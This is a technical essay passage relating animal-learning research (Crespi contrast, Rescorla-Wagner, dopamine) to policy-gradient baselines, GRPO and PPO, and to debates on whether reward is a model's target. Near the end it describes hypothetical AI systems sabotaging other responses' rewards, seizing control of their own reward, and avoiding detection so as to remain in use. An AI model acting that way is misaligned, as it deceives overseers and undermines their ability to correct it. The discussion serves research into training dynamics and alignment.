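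On this definition, a treat that leaves behaviour unchanged is a reward in the everyday sense but not a reinforcer. Skinner later wrote in *Upon Further Reflection* that "People are rewarded, but behavior is reinforced" (quoted by the B. F. Skinner Foundation, 2020). But the psychologist John Staddon argued in 1993 that insisting on "reinforcement" implies too much precision while researchers disagree about the underlying process (quoted in Aubrey Daniels International's *Reward or Reinforce?*).

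### Is the definition circular?

If a reinforcer is defined as whatever strengthens behaviour, the law that reinforcers strengthen behaviour seems empty. The psychologist Leo Postman made this charge against Thorndike's version of the law. He suggested that a critic could reword it as the claim that the animal does what it does because it does it, though he admitted this was probably not quite fair.

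Skinner replied that sorting events by their effects is an ordinary empirical procedure. It would become circular only if someone then explained the strengthening by saying that the event was reinforcing.

Meehl (1950), in *On the Circularity of the Law of Effect*, gave a fuller answer. He imagined a Martian watching a rat that turns right more and more often in a T-shaped maze. Each right turn brings the rat closer to a green wall, the North Pole and a cup of sunflower seeds. By changing these things one at a time, the Martian finds that only the seeds matter. He can then test whether seeds also strengthen lever pressing or chain pulling.

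Meehl therefore defined a reinforcer as a stimulus that strengthens at least one response the animal can learn. His "Weak Law of Effect" predicts that the stimulus will also strengthen the other responses it can learn, except where a stronger response interferes. For example, Meehl thought a very hungry cat could hardly learn to carry fresh liver across a room and put it in a box, even for food. The prediction could be false, so the law isn't true by definition.

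This reply works if a reinforcer found in one experiment remains effective in others. Meehl accounted for hunger by tying each reinforcer to a feeding schedule, since sunflower seeds are weak reinforcers for a rat that has just eaten. Experiments in which the reward changes suggest that he also needed to account for the rewards the animal had received before.

### Rats moved to a smaller reward

*Behavioural responses to unexpected changes in reward quality* recounts the first well-known result, from Elliott in 1928. Elliott trained rats to run a maze for bran mash, then switched the reward to sunflower seeds, which they liked less. The rats slowed down, entered more blind alleys, and ended up slower than rats that had received seeds all along.

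In 1942 Leo Crespi did the same with the amount of food. His rats ran down a straight runway to a goal that held 1, 16 or 256 small pellets, depending on the rat. Those running for more food ran faster. He then gave all of them 16 pellets. The rats that had been getting 256 soon ran more slowly than the 16-pellet rats had been running, and the rats that had been getting 1 ran faster than the 16-pellet rats. Crespi called these the "depression" and "elation" effects, and researchers now call them negative and positive contrast.

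Di Lollo and Lumsden (1962), in *The Crespi Effect*, note that Crespi stopped running the unshifted rats when the reward changed, so he had to extrapolate their later speeds. Kenneth Spence had objected in 1956 that the elation effect might come from extra practice. If the rats were still getting faster when the reward changed, those moved up to 16 pellets would have sped up anyway. This objection doesn't apply to the depression effect, because practice should have made the shifted rats faster, not slower.

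Later results fit that difference. In a thesis on contrast effects, Wheeler describes negative contrast as well established and positive contrast as relatively rare. But other researchers have since produced positive contrast reliably under some conditions, such as a long runway or a constant delay before the food.

Negative contrast doesn't always occur. Wheeler cites a 1962 experiment in which rats' reward shrank in a series of small steps. The rats slowed down gradually, without dropping below the level expected for the smaller reward. According to *Incentive or Habit Learning in Amphibians?*, Papini and colleagues rewarded toads with access to water for either 1,280 or 80 seconds. Toads moved from the long period to the short one adjusted their behaviour but showed no contrast, even though the reward fell in a single large step.

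The result with small steps would be expected if the rats compared each reward with a running average. With Sutton's estimate and κ = 0.1, a reward that drops from 1 to 0.2 in one trial is 0.8 below the estimate. If the reward falls by 0.01 per trial, the estimate falls with it and the gap never exceeds 0.1.

But a policy-gradient baseline does not by itself explain why the rats slowed down. Suppose a rat runs on 90% of trials and dawdles on the rest. Running now earns 0.2, dawdling earns nothing, and the baseline is still 1. Before scaling by the learning rate, the logit of running changes as follows:

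| Action | Probability | Coefficient | Change in the logit of running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run | 0.9 | −0.8 | −0.08 |
| Dawdle | 0.1 | −1 | +0.90 |
| Average | | | +0.018 |

Most trials make running less likely, but the average update makes it more likely, exactly as it would without a baseline. A chance sequence of trials could still produce a temporary slowdown, but a consistent slowdown across groups of rats would be surprising.

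Many researchers think an emotional reaction causes the slowdown, although others disagree. *Behavioural responses to unexpected changes in reward quality* reviews Abram Amsel's theory that an unexpectedly missing reward produces an unpleasant state of frustration. Skinner saw something similar in pigeons. When food stopped coming, they turned away from the key, cooed and flapped their wings, then went back to pecking.

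The slowdown is also temporary. *Reward magnitude shifts* reports that rats switched to a smaller reward will, after relatively few trials, run as fast as rats that have always had it. Speed therefore seems to depend on a rat's current motivation as well as on what it has learned. Morey explains in a thesis on reinforcement that the rapid changes Crespi observed were one reason theorists added a separate "incentive motivation" to habit strength.

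Pigeons show a related effect when they peck a key that is sometimes red and sometimes green. If pecks at both colours have been rewarded equally and the reward for green then falls, the birds peck faster at red, although its reward has not changed. Separate baselines for each colour would not predict this increase, but a baseline averaged over both would at least predict its direction, because a fall in the average raises the advantage of pecking at red.

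### The Rescorla–Wagner rule

In 1972 Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner put the comparison between reward and expectation into a simple equation. Their rule describes Pavlovian learning, where a cue such as a light or a tone comes before an outcome such as food. Every cue has a strength v, and the animal's prediction is the sum of the strengths of all the cues present. After each trial, the strength of every cue that was present changes by

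Δv = α(R − Σv),

where R is the size of the outcome and α is the learning rate. (The full rule also allows the rate to vary between cues and outcomes.) If a light predicts nothing at first, R is 1 and α is 0.2, its strength rises to 0.2, then 0.36, then 0.488, and approaches 1. Each trial adds less because the prediction error, R − Σv, is getting smaller.

When several cues appear together, the rule calculates the error from the sum of their strengths. Suppose the light has a strength of 1 and the experimenter adds a tone with a strength of 0, followed by the usual outcome. The error is 1 − (1 + 0) = 0, so the tone gains no strength, even though the outcome follows it every time. This is how the rule accounts for blocking, Leon Kamin's discovery that animals can fail to learn about an added cue. *Novelty or Surprise?* describes his suspicion that an outcome is no longer surprising when the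 first cue already predicts it. Similarly, in GRPO, when all the answers in a group receive the same reward, each has an advantage of zero.

A cue can acquire a negative strength. If food follows the light alone but not the light and tone together, the tone's strength falls towards −1, which cancels the light's prediction.

### Overexpectation

The rule also predicts that an animal can lose some of what it has learned while the rewards continue. Suppose an experimenter pairs a light and a tone separately with a reward until each has a strength of 1, then presents them together, followed by the same single reward. The combined prediction is 1 + 1 = 2, but the reward is 1, so the error is −1. At a learning rate of 0.2, each cue's strength falls by 0.2.

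| Joint trial | Prediction | Reward | Error | Strength of each cue afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | −1 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 1 | −0.6 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 1.36 | 1 | −0.36 | 0.608 |

Each strength approaches 0.5, where the two cues together predict the reward correctly. If the animal then sees the light alone, it should respond less than before, even though a full reward followed the light on every trial.

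Rescorla tested this in 1970. According to *A Unifying Probabilistic View of Associative Learning*, animals responded less to each cue after the experimenter paired both together with the usual outcome. Blaisdell, Denniston and Miller (2001) list four further demonstrations by other researchers between 1974 and 1996, and one contrary result from 1974. The standard control animals learn about the two cues separately but get no joint trials.

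The explanation requires animals to add the two predictions together. *Alpha-2 agonism in the locus coeruleus impairs learning* (2025) found signs that they do. On the first day of joint trials, animals responded more to two cues together than to a single cue.

*Overexpectation in appetitive pavlovian and instrumental conditioning* (Lattal and Nakajima, 1998) tested the effect in rats with rewards that the animals seek out. In the first experiment, a cue that had gone through joint trials later prompted fewer visits to the food tray than a cue that had not. A second experiment examined two other explanations: that the rats had learned to wait because the food came late in the cue, and that a cue seems different when it appears alone after appearing with another.

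Their third experiment extended the finding to instrumental learning, where the reward depends on what the animal does. The rats responded and received the reward, yet afterwards responded less to the separate cues. This is the closest of these results to a sign reversal in policy-gradient training.

The loss may not be permanent. Rescorla found that responding recovers with time after overexpectation training. *Spontaneous recovery from overexpectation in an insect* concludes that the joint trials do not erase the original associations, so the rule needs revision. Under the rule as written, a reduced strength stays reduced until further training changes it, as a reduced logit does.

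### Dopamine and prediction error

*A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) connected prediction errors with recordings from dopamine neurons in monkeys. These cells fired more when the monkey unexpectedly received juice. Once the monkey had learned that a cue came before the juice, the cells fired at the cue and no longer responded to the juice. If the juice did not arrive, their firing dropped below its normal rate at the time the juice was due. This pattern matches the temporal-difference error that PPO computes from its critic's predictions.

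Learning from a negative prediction error appears to depend partly on the locus coeruleus as well as on dopamine. *Alpha-2 agonism in the locus coeruleus impairs learning* used the drug clonidine to inhibit this small brain region, which is best known for supplying noradrenaline. Animals that received the drug before the joint trials lost less of their responding to the cues when the researchers tested them without it the next day.

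### Cue strengths and action probabilities

The Rescorla–Wagner rule and a policy gradient with a baseline both learn from reward minus expected reward. The rule uses this difference to update a cue's strength, which is a prediction of reward, while the policy gradient uses it to update the policy. The rule is therefore closer to how PPO trains its critic than to how it trains its policy. Both the rule and the critic's training reduce the squared prediction error in small steps.

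When answer B receives less reward than the critic predicts, the error lowers the critic's prediction and also makes the policy less likely to choose B. Only the first effect has a counterpart in the Rescorla–Wagner rule. The rule also stops changing the associative strengths once the predictions are right, whereas a policy gradient with an exact critic keeps shifting probability towards the better answers.

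Psychologists who predict behaviour from a cue's strength need a further assumption, usually that animals respond more when they expect more reward. A rat that visits the food tray less often after joint trials may simply expect less food. Even in the instrumental version, the cues could have reduced responding by lowering the rat's expectation of reward, without weakening the response itself.

Animals also perceive their rewards. A rat sees, smells and eats the pellets, so a smaller meal can leave it hungry or frustrated, which can change how it runs on the next trial before it has learned anything lasting. Language models are usually trained without the grader's score in their input, so the score affects later responses only by changing the parameters.

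## What "reinforced by reward" can mean

Saying that reward "reinforced" an answer can mean at least five different things. For answer B, which earns 0.5, some of them can be true while others are false. The table shows whether each one holds under the two policies from the running example, using a mean baseline. Logit changes leave out the learning rate.

| Claim | A, B and C at 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 | A, B and C at 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 |
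|---|---|---|
| B received a positive reward | True (0.5) | True (0.5) |
| The sampled update after a draw of B pushed B up | False (coefficient −0.25) | True (coefficient +0.25) |
| The expected update pushed B up | False (logit −0.075) | True (logit +0.075) |
| B is likelier after training than before | False if training starts here | True if training starts here and stops early enough |
| B is likelier than if it had earned less | True for one update | True for one update |

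Whether B received a positive reward depends only on the grader. The direction of the sampled update also depends on the baseline the designer chooses, while the direction of the expected update depends only on the rewards and the policy.

Whether B ends up more likely than it started depends on which two points in training are compared. If training starts from the policy on the right and follows the expected update in very small steps, B's probability rises and falls symmetrically, so training later passes exactly through the policy on the left, where B is back at 0.30. Someone who compared only those two policies would conclude that training had not changed B's probability. Skinner's test for a reinforcer, which counts a response before and after a consequence is introduced, is closest to the claim that B ends up more likely than it started.

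The last claim compares what happened with what would have happened if B had received less reward. It can be true even when the update makes B less likely.

### More reward compared with less

Suppose the policy has drawn B and the baseline b is already fixed. The coefficient is R(B) − b, so it rises by exactly as much as the reward does. With b = 0.75 and a learning rate of 0.4, one update changes B's probability from 0.30 as follows:

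| Reward for this draw of B | Coefficient | Probability of B after the update |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.75 | 0.228 |
| 0.25 | −0.50 | 0.251 |
| 0.5 | −0.25 | 0.275 |
| 0.75 | 0 | 0.300 |
| 1 | +0.25 | 0.326 |

A reward of 0.5 leaves B less likely than before, but likelier than a reward of 0 would have left it. This ordering doesn't depend on the learning rate. With a coefficient of c, the gap between B's logit and that of any other answer a changes by

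η c (1 − π(B) + π(a)).

The bracket is always positive, so a larger c improves B's position against every other answer, and B's probability must be higher.

The comparison needs care, because "if B had earned less" has two readings. The table changes the score of a single draw and keeps the baseline at 0.75. If the grader instead changed its rule, so that B always earned x, the policy's mean reward would change too. It would be 0.6 + 0.3x, and B's advantage would be

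x − (0.6 + 0.3x) = 0.7x − 0.6.

The advantage still rises with the reward, but more slowly, and it becomes positive only when x exceeds about 0.857. That number is the average reward of the other two answers, weighted by how often the policy gives them.

A similar result holds for the expected update, and it doesn't need a separate logit for each answer. The gradient of expected reward is Σ R(a) ∇π(a). Raising B's reward by δ adds δ∇π(B) to it, and for a small step this changes B's probability by an extra

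η δ ‖∇π(B)‖².

A squared length can't be negative, so raising B's reward never leaves B less likely than it would have been with the lower reward, even in a network where answers share parameters. In the example, the squared length is 0.3² × 0.86 = 0.0774. With a reward of 0.5, B's expected change in probability is −0.0405 before scaling by the learning rate, about half the fall of −0.0792 it would have had with a reward of 0.

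### The same comparison in GRPO and PPO

In GRPO, changing one response's reward also changes the group's mean and standard deviation. Write A for the response's advantage (r − μ)/σ, where r is its reward, μ is the mean of the G rewards in the group and σ is their population standard deviation. Raising r by a small amount raises μ by 1/G of that amount and changes σ by A/G times it. The quotient rule then gives

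dA/dr = (1 − 1/G − A²/G) / σ.

This is never negative. The advantages in a group add up to 0 and their squares add up to G. If one response has the advantage A, the others add up to −A, so their squares add up to at least A²/(G − 1). Therefore A² + A²/(G − 1) ≤ G, which simplifies to A² ≤ G − 1. The numerator is therefore at least 1 − 1/G − (G − 1)/G = 0.

In the group A, A, B, C, B's advantage is −1.00 if it earns 0, −0.30 if it earns 0.5 and +0.58 if it earns 1. GRPO therefore still pushes B down when it earns 0.5, but less than when it earns 0.

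The derivative is exactly zero when all the other responses have equal rewards. In the group B, C, C, C, B's advantage is +1.73 whenever its reward is higher than C's, whether that reward is 0.1, 0.5 or 1.

This result covers only the response's own coefficient. A new standard deviation also changes the other advantages, and in unusual cases those changes matter more than the change in the response's own. Suppose a policy gives three answers with probabilities 0.05, 0.05 and 0.9, and a group contains one of each, with rewards of 2/3, 1/3 and 0. Raising the best answer's reward to 1 increases its advantage from 1.22 to 1.34, but it also makes the common answer's advantage less negative, from −1.22 to −1.07. For a small step, the increase in the best answer's probability is then about 1% smaller than with the lower reward.

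PPO holds the critic's predictions fixed while computing the advantages. With GAE, raising the final reward by 1 therefore raises the advantage of a token k places before the end by (γλ)ᵏ. This never lowers an advantage, but at λ = 0 it raises only the last token's. Clipping can also remove the difference between a high reward and a higher one, though it can't reverse their order.

Normalizing the advantages can make a token's advantage fall when the response's reward rises. Suppose the three-token response from the PPO example is the whole batch, with λ = 0.95. Raising its final reward from 0.5 to 1 increases all three advantages, but the first token's increases the least. After normalization, the first token's advantage falls from about +0.19 to +0.07. In a large batch, one response hardly affects the mean, so the effect is small.

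None of these derivations extends to a whole training run. With a running-average baseline, for example, an extra 0.5 of reward for one draw of B raises that draw's coefficient by 0.5. It also raises the later baselines, which lowers the coefficients of later draws by 0.5 in total. If those later draws were all B, the coefficients would have the same sum as without the extra reward. The first update also changes which answers the policy draws next.

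### Reward as something that shapes a model

The phrase "reinforced by reward" matters in a debate over what training does to an AI system. The central claim of *Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) is that systems trained by reinforcement learning will not, in general, come to value reward above all else. The essay argues that reward instead shapes the network's internal computations: "reward chisels cognitive grooves into an agent".

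In one of its examples, a person eats pizza with friends. The taste triggers a reward in the brain, credit assignment picks out the thoughts that led to it, such as "the pizza shop is nearby", and those thoughts become more likely in similar situations. In another, a trainer presses a button whenever an AI puts trash in a bin. Turner suggests calling the reward a "cognition-updater", to avoid implying that the AI must enjoy or want it.

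In the pizza story, a reward strengthens whatever came before it, and this pattern fails for B. In an algorithm with a baseline, an evening with a reward of 0.5 would make the decisions that led to it less likely if the person's evenings usually bring 0.75.

Turner partly corrected this in a November 2022 note, acknowledging that the original essay described reward as reinforcing the computations that preceded it, and that this is not true in general. The revised wording is that training uses reward to give more weight to certain actions in certain situations. But the essay still contains the sentence "what reward actually does is reinforce computations which lead to it". A September 2023 note limits the argument to methods such as PPO and REINFORCE. The essay doesn't discuss baselines or advantages, although PPO always uses an advantage and REINFORCE often does.

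The broader claim that reward shapes the model still holds after the correction, because pushing an action's probability down shapes a model as much as pushing it up. But the essay's advice that designers treat reward as a reinforcement schedule that builds up the right computations is harder to apply. If a designer gives B a reward of 0.5 to strengthen it a little, training will weaken B once the policy's average reward passes 0.5, as happened to "party" in the example with "wedding".

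Turner also argues that reward does not express how good outcomes are relative to one another. That goes too far for the expected update in the three-answer example, because only the gaps between scores matter there, as in economists' utility scales. This does not settle what the trained model values.

Another writer in the same debate objected to saying that a model "gets" reward, because in the usual set-up the policy never observes its score. On this view, training resembles asking a hundred dogs to sit and breeding only those that do, more than it resembles giving a dog biscuits.

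The breeding picture is better than the biscuit picture because selection is comparative. A family line that leaves two offspring per parent shrinks as a share of a population whose average is three. The natural policy gradient has the same form: it changes an answer's probability in proportion to that probability times the answer's advantage. B has a fitness of 0.5 in a population that averages 0.75, so its probability falls.

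Even so, the author goes on to say that positive reward makes an action more likely, which again overlooks the baseline. Asked about baselines, the author replied that they don't change what the policy observes, which still never includes the reward. That is correct, but baselines do affect whether the update after B is drawn makes B more likely. The breeding analogy is also misleading because gradient descent adjusts one network step by step and doesn't choose among finished ones.

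### Return, fitness and influence

Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* gives an account closer to how the algorithms work. It builds on the behavioral selection model, which treats an AI's decisions as produced by many "cognitive patterns" that gain or lose influence depending on the behaviour they cause. A pattern might be a circuit that makes the AI reach for trash when it sees some. If reaching for trash leads to high reward, training gives that circuit more influence.

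Redwood Research points out that basic policy-gradient training reinforces each action according to its return, rather than the reward for the whole episode. A system could therefore come to pursue either one, and the two can conflict. They are the same when a language model gets a single score at the end of its response and there is no discounting.

B's return equals its reward, so this formula predicts an upward push of 0.5, which is right for plain REINFORCE but wrong with a mean baseline. An earlier account of the behavioral selection model made a similar simplification and said that the complications in standard implementations don't change the conclusion.

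Treating "rewarded" as "reinforced" mostly works for predicting which of two patterns training favours, because an action with a higher return gets a higher advantage under the same baseline. But a pattern that reliably gets a positive return can still lose influence if the policy's other patterns get higher returns.

Redwood Research discusses two cases in which return and selection diverge further. The first is clipping, which it describes as a limit of about 20% on how far an action's probability can change in one training step. PPO's clipping limits only the change that comes from the token's own update, but past the limit a higher return does add nothing to that change. A system that took large risks for very high returns would then gain less influence than one that pursued influence directly.

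The other case is GRPO's comparison within a group. Redwood Research imagines a response that sabotages the rewards of the other responses to the same prompt. Training would favour it even if its own reward stayed the same. In the group A, A, B, C, if B could reduce the rewards of both A's to 0, its advantage would rise from −0.30 to +1.73, with its own reward still at 0.5. The return alone therefore doesn't determine what GRPO selects, although *Fitness-Seekers* gives no example of a system that has done this.

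### The objection from the objective

Someone could defend the phrase "reinforced by reward" by arguing that baselines are only a calculating device. The expected update is the gradient of expected reward, and advantages are only a less noisy way to estimate it. Each answer contributes its own term, R(a) ∇π(a), to that gradient. B's term, 0.5 ∇π(B), pushes B up, and B falls only because A's term pushes it down harder. On this account, B's reward did reinforce B, but A's larger reward outweighed it.

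This objection is strong because the decomposition is exact. The middle column of the table shows how much each answer's reward contributes to the expected change in B's probability for a small step, before scaling by the learning rate.

| Contribution from | Rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0 | Rewards of 0, −0.5 and −1 |
|---|---|---|
| A's reward | −0.0792 | 0 |
| B's reward | +0.0387 | −0.0387 |
| C's reward | 0 | −0.0018 |
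| Total | −0.0405 | −0.0405 |

The last column shows the argument's weakness. Subtracting 1 from every score leaves the expected update unchanged, but B's own reward now appears to push B down by as much as it previously seemed to push it up. The sign of B's contribution depends on the grader's arbitrary choice of zero, so it can't describe what training did to B.

Each extra point of reward for B adds 0.0774 to the expected change in its probability, wherever the scale starts. The objection is therefore right that reward favours B, but only compared with a smaller reward. "Reward reinforces" is true of the objective in this comparative sense, but it doesn't follow that B becomes more likely.

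The objection also assumes that the expected update is the gradient of expected reward. That assumption fails when training divides by the group's standard deviation or reuses old samples without a full correction.

A commenter on Turner's essay pointed out that reward can be the target of the training procedure without being the target of the policy it produces. The objection from the objective is about the procedure, while Turner is mainly arguing about the policy, so both could be right. We could also settle all five claims about B without knowing whether the model represents reward.

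### Two inferences that fail

Rewarding B doesn't mean reinforcing it in most of the senses in the table. B's reward of 0.5 alone doesn't show whether the sampled update raised B's probability, whether the expected update did, or whether B was more common at the end of training. With an ordinary gradient step, the reward does imply that the expected update left B at least as likely as it would have been with a lower reward.

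Knowing an answer's advantage helps predict whether training will make that answer more likely, but it isn't enough. In the experiments on likelihood displacement, some correct answers became less likely despite a positive advantage.

The error in "it was penalized, so it was trained away" comes earlier, in the word "penalized", which can refer to a negative reward or a negative advantage. An attempt's reward and advantage can have opposite signs. In the verifier training by Garg and colleagues, some failed attempts had negative rewards but positive advantages, so GRPO made them more likely.

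A negative advantage doesn't guarantee removal either, because training rarely samples a rare behaviour and so rarely penalizes it. Suppose a behaviour has a probability of 0.001 and an advantage of −1. The expected change in its logit is proportional to its probability, so at a learning rate of 0.4 the logit falls by only 0.0004 per update. After 1,000 expected updates, the behaviour would still have more than half its original probability.

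The penalty may also remove one expression of a tendency and leave its cause in place. Redwood Research discusses "honest tests", in which developers truthfully offer an AI control over its own reward inside an isolated environment. An AI that cares only about reward on the current episode would probably accept. If the developers then train against accepting, the AI might stop wanting reward, or it might learn to disbelieve such offers. Training might also favour a system that avoids detection because it wants to remain in use. All of these would make the penalized response less likely. This is an argument about what could happen, not an experimental result, but it shows why a falling response rate doesn't establish that the underlying tendency has gone.

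Upward pushes are ambiguous in a similar way. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent in a video game where the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent still ran to the right. In the training levels, "go to the coin" and "go right" had led to the same reward. It can therefore be correct to say that training reinforced the agent's behaviour without it being clear which behaviour was reinforced.

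### Records that would settle a case

People who ask whether training reinforced a behaviour usually mean a class of responses, such as those that contain code. A class can become more likely even if some of its members get zero reward. Suppose A and C contain code and B doesn't. The expected update lowers B's probability, so the share of responses with code must rise, even though C has a reward of 0. An investigator therefore has to decide which responses count as the behaviour before collecting any of the following records.

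| Record | What it can establish |
|---|---|
| How often the policy produced the behaviour at each stage | Whether updates acted on it directly, and how often |
| The reward for each response | Whether the grader rewarded it, and by how much compared with other responses |
| The advantage used in each update | Which way each response's or token's own coefficient pushed |
| Whether clipping removed the push | Whether that coefficient had any effect at a given gradient step |
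| The probability of the same responses before and after an update | Whether they became more likely, whatever the cause |
| A rerun with the reward altered | Whether the size of the reward made a difference |

Only a rerun directly tests the comparative claim. It must start from the same parameters and optimizer state and use the same sampled responses. The investigator changes one reward, recomputes every advantage that depends on it, takes the update and measures the probabilities again. For a draw of B at a learning rate of 0.4 with a baseline of 0.75, B's probability is 0.275 after the original update, which used a reward of 0.5, and 0.228 after a rerun with a reward of 0. Earning 0.5 instead of 0 therefore left B's probability about 0.046 higher, even though the original update lowered it.

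A statement of the result should specify the alternative reward. A reward of 0 isn't neutral here, because it pushes B down. A reward of 0.75 would leave B unchanged, and compared with that, the reward of 0.5 lowered B by about 0.025.

A single rerun tests one sampled update. To estimate the expected update, the investigator can draw many fresh batches from the same saved model, compute the update for each, and average them without applying any. A large average drop in a behaviour's probability would show that updates at that point tended to make the behaviour less likely, even if the batch used in the actual run made it more likely.

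Testing a claim about a whole run takes much more computation. Two runs with the same random seed produce identical responses only until the altered reward changes the policy enough to change a response. From then on, they train on different data. As with Geodesic's toy policies, a few early draws can then change the outcome, so one pair of runs could differ for reasons that have little to do with the reward being tested. The investigator would need many runs with each reward to compare how often the behaviour appears in each set.
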